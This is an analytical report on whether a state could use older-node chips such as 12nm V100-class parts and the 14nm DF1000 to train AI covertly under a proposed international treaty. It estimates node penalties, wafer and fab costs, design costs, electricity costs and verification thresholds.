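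Communication between chips lowers the compute-bound share again. *Defying Moore* cites a 2020 study that found a perfect version of one common step, combining results from all the chips, would speed up training by 10–40%. That step therefore took 9–29% of training time, and smaller transistors would do little to shorten it. Including it lowers that share to between 69% and 88%, and the gain from 12nm to 3nm to between 2.8 and 5.5.

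AI companies rarely publish such a breakdown for their largest runs, so the range is hard to narrow. The upper end may be too high for another reason. By the researchers' scaling figures, moving from 12nm to 5nm should make arithmetic 8.9 times faster on a die of the same size. The H100 is only 7.9 times faster than the V100, even with five years of design improvements. Power is a likely constraint, since the H100 draws more than twice as much as the V100 and the formula sets no limit on it.

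### The DF1000, a real 14nm chip

Dongfang Suanxin, a Shanghai start-up with state backing, launched a 14nm AI chip called the DF1000 in July 2026. *Nvidia's future challenger?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company rates the chip at 520 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, and its memory bandwidth at 6.4 terabytes per second. The company stacks ordinary memory directly on the processor, which shortens the path data travels and avoids the need for HBM. The chip also has circuits that software can reconfigure for different tasks.

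The DF1000's claimed peak is 88% of the simulated G5's, so the G5's speed is within reach for a chip of this generation. The DF1000 could owe its speed to a better design or simply to more silicon, because the headline specifications don't give its area. At the V100's density, its claimed 520 trillion FLOP/s would take about 3,400 mm² of silicon, or four very large dies. At the G5's density, it would take about 730 mm², which fits on one die.

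TrendForce's *China's Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (2026) puts the DF1000's arithmetic speed at 52.6% of the H100's and its memory bandwidth at nearly twice the H100's. Applying the same speed-up formula to those ratios gives an estimate for training. If an H100 spends 90% of its time on compute-bound work and the rest on bandwidth-bound work, the DF1000 would be 57% as fast. If the compute-bound share were 64%, it would be 71% as fast. It would match the H100 only if that share fell to about a third.

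Yet the company displayed the slogan "14nm≈4nm" at a conference that month, according to 东方财富网's *东方算芯展出DF1000* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The slogan is easier to defend for inference, which means running a finished model, because generating text one piece at a time depends mainly on memory bandwidth, and the DF1000 has more of it than the H100. 网易's *魏少军下场造芯！14nm超越4nm，东方算芯凭什么？* (2026) reports that the launch emphasised inference, although 新浪网's *破局算力桎梏、架构换道超车* (2026) reports that the company also offers the chip for training.

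### What the DF1000 would have to cost

Dongfang Suanxin's headline specifications leave out the DF1000's price, power draw and memory capacity, and no independent benchmark has surfaced. 凤凰网's *摆脱制程依赖！东方算芯3D AI芯片DF1000首次展出* (2026) calls the 520 trillion figure "measured" but doesn't identify who measured it.

In November 2025 Wei Shaojun, the company's founder, claimed that a 14nm design with stacked memory performed 2 trillion FLOP/s per watt, according to Tom's Hardware's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon*. The DF1000 would draw 260 W if it matched that efficiency, or about 1,250 W if it only matched the V100's. Four years of electricity would cost between $950 and $4,550 under the standard assumptions, compared with $2,550 for an H100.

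An H100 at its $34,000 market price costs $36,550 over its life, including electricity. At equal utilisation, the DF1000 does 52.6% as much work, so it could cost up to $19,200 over its life and still match the H100's cost per FLOP. Subtracting electricity leaves between $14,700 and $18,300 for the chip.

The DF1000 compares much less favorably if the H100 is valued at the illustrative production cost of $4,000, because the lifetime limit falls to about $3,440. A 260-watt DF1000 would have to cost less than $2,500 to make, and electricity alone would push a 1,250-watt version over the limit.

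In a speech translated in Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert*, Wei also said that a very large computing centre built with this technology would use 85% less energy than "traditional architectures" and cost 57% as much. Wei doesn't define the traditional system in the speech. If the figure of 2 trillion FLOP/s per watt refers to the same technology, an 85% saving implies that the traditional system achieves only 0.3 trillion, which is below the V100's 0.4 trillion and the H100's 1.4 trillion. Wei was therefore probably not comparing the technology with leading NVIDIA chips, and the 57% is not a node penalty.

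Stacking could make the chip cheaper or more expensive. Mujtaba (2026), in *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech*, reports that the company believes its stacked memory has a cost advantage over HBM. But bonding memory to a processor requires very precise alignment, and the finished stack is hard to cool. Tom's Hardware notes that these problems could reduce yield and raise costs. According to TrendForce, Wei has also acknowledged that stacking several layers of silicon often lowers yield.

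### Production and successors

Reports conflict on whether shipments of the DF1000 have begun. Chen reported on 13 July that the chip was ready for mass production and that the company expected shipments to begin by the end of 2026. Four days later, 东方财富网 reported that volume deliveries had already started. Neither report gives the number of chips, so the design cost per chip is unknown.

The next model, the DF2000, was due in the fourth quarter of 2026 and the DF3000 a year later, according to 凤凰网's *全球首颗大算力3D芯片！东方算芯DF1000发布* (2026). No report of a DF2000 launch had appeared by early December. Wei told China Daily that the next generation would "tape out" by the end of the year, meaning the company would finish the design and send it for manufacturing (*New AI chip to boost computing hardware*, 2026). Large shipments before 2027 are therefore unlikely.

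The company aims to double performance with each generation. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, the DF3000 would reach 2,080 trillion FLOP/s in late 2027, about half the speed of Rubin. Wei doesn't expect design to make up for the older process indefinitely. TrendForce reports that Wei still sees access to advanced nodes as the ultimate limit on the performance of Chinese chips.

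## The case that a state would pay the extra cost

A cost that would ruin an AI company might not stop a government that wanted an AI system for military or political power. This leads to a third view of older chips, which depends much less on the exact size of the node penalty:

1. A state seeking a strategic capability does not try to minimise its cost per FLOP.
2. The capability takes a finite amount of computing.
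3. Factories running older processes can make enough chips to supply that computing.
4. An agreement therefore cannot rely on the price of older chips to deter cheating.

The premise about states comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The figures for the amount of computing come from treaty proposals, and the evidence that 12nm and 14nm chips can train AI systems comes from *Defying Moore* and the makers of the DF1000.

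### Costs a state might accept

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how governments such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance. They assume that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars on AI and perhaps billions more on evading the checks. They warn that a state may still be able to use a method that companies avoid because it costs more.

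They suggest that a state might split a training run that needs 100,000 H100s across 20 data centres, which would be harder to find than one large site. They say a 30% increase in cost from doing this would be well within the state's budget. A state might also run its chips at 20% utilisation instead of 40%, so that training looked like ordinary use of a finished model. Training would then take twice as long or need twice as many chips, which they think might still be acceptable. Neither example involves older chips, but a doubling is close to the two- to threefold cost penalty that CSET's prices imply for using 16/12nm chips instead of 5nm ones.

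Scher and Thiergart want verification and enforcement to make violations several orders of magnitude more costly, for example by making a banned training run take over 100 times as long. Even CSET's tenfold penalty falls far short of that. They add that weaker measures can still help in combination, so a threefold or tenfold penalty would have some value alongside other obstacles.

All of this is an assumption about how states would behave, chosen to make the checks robust. It is sensible for that purpose, but it isn't evidence that any particular state would pay. Cost also limits a state that doesn't try to minimise it, because at ten times the price the same budget buys a tenth as much computing.

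### How much computing a violation takes

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. It would also ban further training above 10²³ FLOP for models that exist when it takes effect. Scher and colleagues describe these thresholds as best guesses.

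Other proposals set higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP. Two separate proposals, one by Miotti and colleagues and one by Aguirre, would require a licence for training above 10²⁵ FLOP and ban it above 10²⁷ FLOP.

The table shows how many 12nm V100s would reach each threshold in 100 days at 40% utilisation. The power column uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, scaled down to the V100's lower power rating.

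| Training compute (FLOP) | V100s running for 100 days | Approximate site power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 23 | 10 kW |
| 10²³ | 230 | 100 kW |
| 10²⁴ | 2,300 | 1 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 23,000 | 10 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 2.3 million | 1,000 MW |

At 10²⁴ FLOP, an older fab could easily supply the processors. A wafer holds about 63 dies of this size, so at a 50% yield, the 2,300 chips needed would take about 75 wafers. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the chips would take over 70,000 wafers, and the site would draw as much power as a large power station produces. Whether older nodes are good enough therefore depends heavily on which compute threshold matters.

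The site might also escape notice. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. A 12nm cluster near that limit could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 100 days. Older chips make hiding harder, since 10 MW of H100s would have 3.4 times the peak speed of 10 MW of 12nm chips. CSET's efficiency trend implies that 28nm chips would need about 2.5 times as much power as 12nm chips for the same work. That would make a 28nm site performing 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days visible, but one performing 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time would need only 2.5 MW.

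But a state could cross a treaty threshold without gaining a strategic capability. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and had openly released many of them. A state would gain little by building thousands of old chips to train a model it could download. To get ahead, it would need more computing or better algorithms. The drafters say nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and it could be well beyond what an older fab can supply.

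Training an existing model further is a more attractive violation, because someone else has already paid for most of the computing. About 230 V100s could reach the 10²³ limit in 100 days.

Better algorithms would also reduce how much computing a state needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing required for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, about two years of progress would offset a tenfold node penalty. Their draft restricts research on AI algorithms partly for this reason, and the offset would be smaller if the restrictions worked.

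### Why the draft treaty goes back to 28nm

The draft defines "advanced computer chips" as those made on 28nm or more advanced processes. *Article II* of the online treaty draft linked to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the same definition. This definition is broader than the 16/14nm line in US export controls, and it includes 28nm chips, which the US subsidy rules count as legacy.

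Scher and colleagues give no reason for choosing 28nm in their notes on the definitions or on chip production. One possible reason is that a fixed limit on training needs a broader definition than an export control. An export control can succeed by keeping a rival behind, but enough slow chips can still exceed a fixed limit. The penalties reconstructed from CSET's figures would also support a line near 28nm, because they rise steeply on processes older than that.

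The 28nm line mainly affects states outside the coalition. Members could not sell them chips at 28nm or better, or the equipment to make such chips, without authorisation. Members could still freely trade non-AI chips, and the equipment to make them, with each other. Inside the coalition, inspectors would monitor factories that make AI chips or could make them. The drafters leave the precise definition to an annex, which would determine whether inspectors visited a 28nm factory that normally makes chips for cars.

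The definition also leaves out chips made on processes older than 28nm. The draft treats AI chips as a subset of advanced chips, so, read literally, its rules for tracking AI chips would not cover one made at 40nm. The ban on large training runs would still apply, because it is based on the number of operations, whatever hardware is used.

Monitoring would be harder at 28nm than the drafters suggest. In arguing that it is feasible, they point out that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, that only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet machines, and that two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. They expect inspectors to recognise AI chips partly by their large amounts of that memory. But a 28nm fab needs no extreme ultraviolet machine, and the 14nm DF1000 uses no high-bandwidth memory. A state could therefore avoid several of the bottlenecks that make leading chips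 easy to track.

### Hidden fabs and ordinary fabs

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a fab capable of making frontier AI chips is currently too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to hold for the coming years. But as the computing needed for a violation falls, a smaller and simpler fab becomes sufficient, and controls on fabs weaken. They don't expect these controls to be the first part of an agreement to fail, because a hidden fab would still be easier to find than the data centre using its chips. They suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips.

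Their argument is about feasibility and doesn't depend on the price of older chips. It also concerns fabs that a state builds in secret. A state with an ordinary 28nm fab doesn't need to hide the building and could make AI chips there alongside its usual products. Diverting 75 wafers from a commercial fab's output would be much harder to notice than building a new fab.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how inspectors could look for this kind of cheating by putting instruments on the machines to count production, checking purchases of materials against declared output, and monitoring everything that leaves the site. Baker proposes these measures only for factories making cutting-edge AI chips, of which Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20. Extending them to older processes would mean inspecting many more factories, most of which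 have nothing to do with AI.

Other verification work touches on older chips only indirectly:

- Scher and Thiergart say that tracking the supply chain will work only if alternative ways of making chips don't become viable. They adopt the US criteria for an AI chip, which are total performance, performance per unit of area, or marketing for data centres. A modest chip on an older process could fall short of the performance tests and still be useful in large numbers.
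- Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, define a large cluster as one with the computing power of thousands of high-end chips, so enough older chips would count. They expect violations to become easier over time and doubt that any agreement could prevent them indefinitely. Rules on hardware manufacturing are one of their options for buying time.
- Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is one of three proposals in which Koopmanschap and Barten find fab inspections. Only two of the eight they compare include export controls on fab equipment.

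Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips may be unaccounted for. A cheating state that had hidden some of those would have little reason to make slower chips in its older fabs. Older fabs matter most to a state that failed to stockpile leading chips before an agreement, or that export controls had already cut off from them.

### What money may not buy

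A state willing to pay any price still has to find someone to sell it chipmaking equipment. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists ways to restrict chip production, including monitoring for new fabs, controlling chipmaking machines and silicon wafers, and limiting fabs to authorised designs. Wafer controls could affect fabs using any process, but they would also disrupt the supply of ordinary chips.

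Time is another constraint. Scher and colleagues suggest that if the world dismantled its AI chips and their supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. This is a strong reply to the claim that a state could simply pay, but it applies mainly to states starting from nothing. China already has the factories, though it would still need a year or more to design a chip, and would then have to manufacture it and connect thousands of copies.

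The project would also need people who could keep it secret. Scher and colleagues estimate that a few hundred researchers are critical to frontier AI development, and they propose interviews, employment checks and rewards for whistleblowers. Using older chips would add chip designers and factory staff to the people who might reveal the project.

Being discovered could harm the state far more than paying for the chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the proposed treaty describes sanctions, asset restrictions and, if other methods fail, narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. MIRI also argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, fabs and cloud access could deter and detect states that refused to join. Its proposal could therefore work even if a state can afford older chips, but only if the coalition finds out about them.

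### A rival with leading chips

In an open race, a state using older chips would probably keep falling behind. Scher and Thiergart note that whoever has the most computing may continue to have the most capable systems, because everyone can benefit from better algorithms. They cite an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year as it did the year before. If the state on older chips made no improvements, a node penalty of three would grow to almost nine in four years. The actual increase would be smaller, because some of the yearly gain comes from design changes that the state could copy.

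If an agreement has stopped other states' large training runs, a cheater can move ahead of them even with slow chips. Its advantage lasts only until they find out, because under the draft treaty they would still have their monitored leading chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who feared a covert project might consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The cheater would then be racing against faster hardware, so it would need to finish before anyone discovered the project. Slower chips would make the training take longer, unless the cheater used more of them, and that would give other states more time to find it.

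## What the silicon costs at each node

A cheating state could make up for slow chips by building more of them. The cost of the extra silicon depends on wafer prices, yield, who owns the fab and how many chips the design cost is spread over.

### Wafer prices in 2026

TSMC doesn't comment on its prices, which vary by customer and volume, so every public figure is an estimate or a rumour. The figures for the leading nodes agree fairly well. Epoch AI converts TSMC's revenue into wafer counts using median prices of $17,500 per wafer at 5nm, $18,500 at 4nm and $20,000 at 3nm. The usual figure for 2nm is $30,000, but it comes only from press reports. Tom's Hardware gives it as a maximum, while TrendForce's *TSMC to Implement a Significant Price Hike* (2025) gives it as a minimum.

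Prices for older nodes are much less certain. At 28nm, the lowest figure is the rumoured $3,000 from 2014. An analyst estimated that Apple paid $5,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's wafer pricing now $18,000 for a 3nm wafer*. *Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), a study of chip costs from the University of California, San Diego, used $7,600 at 28nm and $11,100 at 16nm. The 16nm process was nearly new at the time, and the study's figures may be closer to what a small customer pays.

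CSET estimated in 2020 that a 16/12nm wafer cost only $3,984. Two other sources together imply a middle figure of about $5,900. Zafar's *Apple A13 & Beyond* reported a 2019 forecast of $12,500 for a 5nm wafer, and *Defying Moore*, which cites that article, puts the 5nm price at 2.11 times the 12nm price. A large customer today probably pays between $4,000 and $6,000 for a 12nm wafer, though no recent quote confirms this.

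| Node | Price per wafer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 28nm | $3,000–$7,600 | Press, analyst and academic estimates for 2013–2016 |
| 16/12nm | $4,000–$11,100 | CSET for 2020, Khazraee and colleagues for 2016 |
| 7nm | $9,300–$10,000 | CSET for 2020, press for 2018 |
| 5nm | $16,000–$19,000 | Epoch AI |
| 3nm | $17,000–$22,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2nm | about $30,000 | Press reports from 2025 |
| 1.6nm | up to $45,000 | A rumour from 2025 |

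Prices are now rising on nearly every node. In 2025 TrendForce still thought TSMC might lower its prices for mature processes. By June 2026, unnamed sources were describing increases of roughly 5–10% on 7nm and all newer nodes, according to Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes*.

TSMC has told customers that its mature processes, those older than 7nm, will cost more from January 2027. In *报道：台积电已通知客户，成熟制程2027年1月起涨价*, a Chinese financial news report, 赵 expects the increase to be a single-digit percentage. It would be TSMC's first such increase in over three years. The AI boom has raised demand for the power-management chips made on these processes, and TSMC's Taiwanese competitors have already raised their prices several times.

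Estimates of the 2027 increases have grown during the year:

- In July, TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* gave a ceiling of 10% for both groups.
- Shilov (2026), in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*, reported a basic rise of 5–10% on advanced nodes, plus 10–15% for customers who want more AI chip capacity than they first ordered.
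- In November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported that some TSMC customers might also have to pay in advance.

### Why transistors have nearly stopped getting cheaper

The cost of a transistor is the price of the wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. For decades density rose much faster than wafer prices, and each generation cut the cost per transistor by about 30%. Now density and wafer prices rise at similar rates. Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, argues that wafer cost per unit area is rising faster than density.

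Wafers cost more at newer nodes because making them takes more steps and more expensive machines. In 2020, an extreme ultraviolet machine cost about $120 million, and a 5nm wafer could have up to fourteen layers that needed one. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month costs $16 billion at 5nm and $28–30 billion at 2nm. Fabs once reused 60–70% of their equipment for the next process, but new transistor shapes and power wiring make much of it obsolete.

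Density is also rising more slowly, mainly because on-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking. According to *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a memory cell on TSMC's improved 3nm process is the same size as at 5nm, and the next generation gains less than 20%. AI chips use a lot of this memory. The H100's largest cache alone holds 50 megabytes.

Heat can cancel the remaining benefit. If a chip can't run all its transistors at full speed without overheating, extra transistors add less useful arithmetic. Khazraee and colleagues found that, for such chips, silicon cost slightly more per operation at 28nm than at 40nm.

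The best-known evidence for a flat cost per transistor is Milind Shah's chart from a short course at the 2023 International Electron Devices Meeting. It shows the cost of 100 million gates (small groups of transistors) relative to the cost at 28nm. Tom's Hardware describes the later values as flat or even increasing, and Or-Bach quotes the slide's claim that cost scaling "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen". Or-Bach had predicted this in 2014 and runs a company that promotes stacking chips as an alternative to shrinking transistors. Neither article gives the wafer prices or yields that Shah used.

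The price of a 12nm wafer could explain much of the conflict between Shah's chart and the scaling table in *Defying Moore*. The table below keeps the paper's density and yield assumptions but replaces its wafer prices with $10,000 at 7nm, $17,500 at 5nm and $20,000 at 3nm.

| Node | Transistor cost in *Defying Moore* (12nm = 1) | Updated, with 12nm wafers at $6,000 | Updated, with 12nm wafers at $4,000 |
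|---|---|---|---|
| 12nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7nm | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| 5nm | 0.52 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| 3nm | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.95 |

If 12nm wafers cost $4,000, the cost per transistor is close to Shah's flat line. At $6,000, newer transistors are still cheaper, but a 3nm transistor costs about a third less than a 12nm one instead of half as much.

The cost per transistor fell more for NVIDIA's chips. Rubin has 2.1 times as many transistors per square millimetre as the H100, and a 3nm wafer costs 14% more than a 5nm one, so each transistor costs a little over half as much before yield losses. But *The pace of progress, 4 years later* puts the density gain from TSMC's 3nm processes at about 35%, which alone would make transistors about 15% cheaper. NVIDIA probably got the rest of the density gain by packing the chip more tightly.

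The cost per transistor may rise beyond 3nm. A 2nm wafer at $30,000 would need 50% more working transistors than a 3nm wafer to cost the same per transistor. Bajarin estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 at 5nm and roughly $11 at 1.6nm. The 1.6nm figure is the middle of a wide range, and Bajarin is more confident that the cost is rising than he is about the exact amount.

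### Pricing an H100's worth of 12nm silicon

Companies rarely publish yield, the share of dies that work, but it can be inferred from Bajarin's 5nm estimate of $5.40 per billion transistors. At that rate, the H100's 80 billion transistors cost $432. A $17,500 wafer holds about 63 H100 dies, so each would cost $278 if every die worked. The two costs match if about 64% of the dies work. At a rounded yield of 65%, an H100's silicon costs $427.

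The V100 is almost the same size, so a 12nm wafer also holds about 63 of them. Matching the H100's transistor count takes 3.8 V100-sized dies, and matching its peak FLOP/s takes 7.9. The silicon penalty is then:

**Silicon penalty = dies needed × (12nm wafer price ÷ 12nm yield) ÷ (5nm wafer price ÷ 5nm yield)**

Yield matters because TSMC's customers generally pay for the whole wafer, including the dies that don't work. *Supply Chain Aware Computer Architecture* (Ning, Tziantzioulis and Wentzlaff) notes that yields usually improve the longer a process has been in production, so a mature 12nm line might do better than 65%. The table gives the total silicon cost, with the penalty against the H100's $427 in brackets.

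| 12nm wafer price | 12nm yield | Same transistors (3.8 dies) | Same FLOP/s (7.9 dies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 65% | $370 (0.9) | $770 (1.8) |
| $4,000 | 80% | $300 (0.7) | $630 (1.5) |
| $6,000 | 65% | $560 (1.3) | $1,160 (2.7) |
| $6,000 | 80% | $450 (1.1) | $940 (2.2) |

As with CSET's reference chip, matching transistors makes the older process look slightly better than it is, while matching FLOP/s makes it look worse because the comparison includes five years of design improvements. A fair silicon penalty against the H100 is therefore between the values in the two columns, which are roughly 1 and 2.5.

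The penalty is higher against Rubin, whose two dies cost about $960 at the same yield. Matching their 16-bit speed would take 32 V100s, with about $3,130 of silicon at the lower wafer price. The V100 silicon would therefore cost 3.2 times as much as Rubin's, or 1.6 times as much if the chips are matched by transistor count.

The high price of leading wafers keeps these penalties down. If a 5nm wafer cost $12,500, as in the 2019 forecast, the penalty for matching the H100's FLOP/s with $4,000 wafers would be 2.5 instead of 1.8. The move to 2nm could also lower the penalties. If a 2nm chip did 20% more arithmetic per square millimetre than Rubin and its wafers cost 50% more, its silicon would cost 25% more per FLOP/s, and the V100's penalty would fall from 3.2 to 2.6.

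The 2027 increases will have little effect on the 12nm cost penalty if TSMC raises old and new prices by similar percentages. The surcharge for AI capacity would make more difference. If a customer on a leading process paid both the 10% rise and the 15% surcharge while 12nm prices rose by 5%, the penalty would fall from 1.8 to 1.5.

### What it costs to own the fab

All of those prices include the foundry's profit, which a state with its own fab would not have to pay. CSET's price of $3,984 for a 16/12nm wafer consists of $993 of capital and $2,990 of other costs and markup. SemiWiki reports that, on average, TSMC's operating profit is about 36% of revenue and its costs other than depreciation are another 36%. At those shares, the wafer's price would include about $1,430 of profit and $1,440 of running costs. This split is rough because margins differ between processes.

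The capital cost per wafer depends on the age of the fab and how busy it is. CSET estimated that a fab costs $11,220 for each wafer it can process per year at 16/12nm, and $16,746 at 5nm. Bajarin's estimate for 5nm is about $26,700, so CSET's figures may be too low. By CSET's estimate, a 12nm fab with capacity for 10,000 wafers a month would cost $1.35 billion. Spread over five years of full production, that is $2,240 per wafer. If the owner needed only a tenth of the capacity, the cost per wafer would be $22,400.

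The next table prices enough V100-sized dies to match an H100's FLOP/s, at a 65% yield. It compares them first with TSMC's price for the H100 silicon, $427, and then with TSMC's approximate cost to produce it, $274.

| Source of 12nm wafers | Cost per wafer | Silicon to match an H100 | Against TSMC's price | Against TSMC's production cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | $4,000 | $770 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
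| Own fab, equipment written off | $1,440 | $280 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Own new fab, fully used | $3,680 | $710 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Own new fab, one-tenth used | $23,840 | $4,610 | 10.8 | 16.8 |

A state with an old, busy fab could make 12nm silicon for about what it costs TSMC to make the equivalent at 5nm. It would still give up what it could have earned by selling those wafers, and rising mature-node prices increase that loss.

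A new fab that serves one small customer has a silicon penalty above 10. The true penalty is higher than the table shows, because the fab must pay most of its staff and maintenance costs even when its machines are idle. Diverting wafers from a commercial fab is therefore the cheapest way to cheat, and it is also the easiest to hide.

Even in the worst case, the silicon costs little compared with the price of a finished chip. The H100's silicon costs $427, little more than 1% of the chip's $34,000 market price. A state that paid $4,610 for the equivalent silicon would spend less than a seventh of that market price, not counting memory, packaging and servers.

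### SMIC's 7nm process

SMIC makes 7nm chips without extreme ultraviolet machines, so it has to print the finest layers in several passes. Each extra pass takes machine time and increases the risk of defects. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reports rumours of poor yields, especially on large data centre chips. It says that China's advanced logic fabs would not be viable without subsidies, but that these subsidies are tiny compared with those China has given its electric car, steel and solar industries.

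SMIC publishes neither a price nor a yield for this process. To see how much yield matters, suppose its wafers cost $10,000, as TSMC's 7nm wafers did at launch, which is probably optimistic. A wafer holds about 62 dies the size of NVIDIA's 7nm A100, and matching an H100's FLOP/s takes 3.2 of those dies.

| Yield at 7nm | Silicon to match an H100 | Penalty against the H100's silicon |
|---|---|---|
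| 65% | $790 | 1.8 |
| 40% | $1,280 | 3.0 |
| 20% | $2,560 | 6.0 |

At a 65% yield, the 7nm silicon costs about as much as the V100's 12nm silicon does at $4,000 per wafer. At lower yields it costs more, so a state that pushed its tools to 7nm could pay more for silicon than one that stayed at 12nm. However, the 7nm chips would use less electricity, and smaller dies would lose less to defects.

The losses have not stopped production. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei, SMIC's main customer for AI chips, had run tens of thousands of wafers for its Ascend 910B on SMIC's 7nm and 6nm-class processes by October 2024. They also estimate that Huawei's own network of fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment that year. The Chinese state has evidently been willing to support expensive chips, at least when it also wants an independent chip industry.

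### Design cost and small production runs

The one-off cost of designing a chip matters most for small projects, and it rises on newer processes. Ning and colleagues explain that smaller transistors have more complicated layout rules, and that the design software must check each wire and transistor against more neighbours. *Moonwalk* analyses when the lower design cost of an older process outweighs its higher running costs.

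Khazraee and colleagues added up the one-off costs of a specialised chip: salaries, design software, licences for ready-made circuits, package design and photomasks. They did this for eight processes from 250nm to 16nm and four uses, including deep learning. For each process they then searched for the cheapest server, varying the die size, the number of chips and the voltage, and simulated the cooling to make sure the chips wouldn't overheat. A project's total cost is the one-off costs plus the cost of buying and running enough servers.

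For deep learning, they used an existing academic chip design and required a fast response, which ruled out processes older than 40nm. The last row below, calculated from their figures, shows where each process has the lowest total cost.

| | 40nm | 28nm | 16nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total one-off cost | $3.3 million | $4.3 million | $8.6 million |
| Photomasks alone | $1.25 million | $2.25 million | $5.7 million |
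| Buying and running servers, per trillion operations per second | $100 | $44 | $18 |
| Cheapest capacity range (trillion operations per second) | 190–18,600 | 18,600–163,000 | above 163,000 |

Khazraee and colleagues express these ranges as the amount a company would otherwise spend on GPUs. For deep learning, 40nm is the best choice when that amount is between $3 million and $326 million. The upper figure is so high because they compared against an old GPU without matrix units. A 40nm project replacing $326 million of GPU spending would cost about $5 million.

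Their results therefore favour older processes only for fairly small AI projects. A capacity of 163,000 trillion operations per second is about 1,300 V100s. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days takes 2,300 V100s, enough to make 16nm cheaper than 28nm. Reaching 10²³ FLOP in the same time takes 230, and 28nm would be the cheapest. The comparison is rough because their operations differ from the V100's.

Design costs at the leading edge have since grown a great deal, so a project must be larger before the newer process becomes cheaper. Tom's Hardware cites a projection of $725 million for a 2nm chip, although that probably covers a whole family of products. At the $4,000 wafer price, the silicon needed to match an H100's FLOP/s costs about $345 more at 12nm. If a 5nm design costs $500 million and a 12nm design $100 million, 12nm would remain cheaper up to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, counting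 only silicon and design. Including the older chips' larger electricity bill would make that number much lower.

According to a chart on the website of Cadence, which makes chip design software, the cost per transistor still falls with each new process in a run of 100 million chips, but changes much less in a run of 300,000.

A covert project could be even smaller. Performing 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days takes 23,000 V100-sized chips. A $100 million design adds about $4,350 to the cost of each, while the silicon in each costs less than $150 at foundry prices. If the project makes only 2,300 chips, the design adds $43,500 per chip. Even the $8.6 million that Khazraee and colleagues estimated for a 16nm deep learning chip would add $3,700 to each of 2,300 chips.

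Ning and colleagues point out that designers can reduce this cost by laying out and checking a block once, then repeating it, because an AI chip consists largely of identical blocks. A state could also reuse a design that someone has already paid for. China, for example, already has the 14nm DF1000 and could order more wafers from the same masks.

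## What the electricity costs over a chip's life

A state with an established 12nm fab could match an H100 with silicon worth about $300 to $1,200, but it would spend more on electricity. Under the standard assumptions, the V100s that equal one H100 use about $8,650 of electricity over four years, while the H100 uses $2,550. The extra $6,100 is small compared with the H100's market price of $34,000, but probably more than the H100 costs to make.

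### Why smaller transistors use less energy

A transistor switches by charging or discharging a small electrical load, which consists of its own gate and the wires attached to it. The energy this takes is roughly:

**Energy per switch = capacitance × voltage²**

Capacitance is the charge the load holds per volt, and it falls as transistors and wires shrink. Until the mid-2000s, designers could also lower the voltage with each generation. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* traces this pattern, known as Dennard scaling, to a 1974 paper co-written by Robert Dennard of IBM. Each generation typically shrank every dimension to 0.7 of its previous length. With capacitance and voltage also reduced to 0.7, each switch used about a third as much energy (0.7 × 0.7²).

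Voltage then nearly stopped falling, because a transistor leaks some current even when it is off, and designing it to switch at a lower voltage makes the leak much worse. At constant voltage, the same shrink saves only 30%, the top of the 20–30% range TSMC gives for each generation.

Google's chip designers compared the energy of basic operations at 45nm and at 7nm, about five generations apart. Cadence gives the average improvement as 2.6-fold, slightly less than a single generation of Dennard scaling used to deliver. The gains were also uneven, according to a reader's notes on the Google paper, kevins981's *#10 Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (2021):

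| Operation | Energy improvement, 45nm to 7nm |
|---|---|
| Addition | 2.4–4.3 times |
| Multiplication | 2.1–3.2 times |
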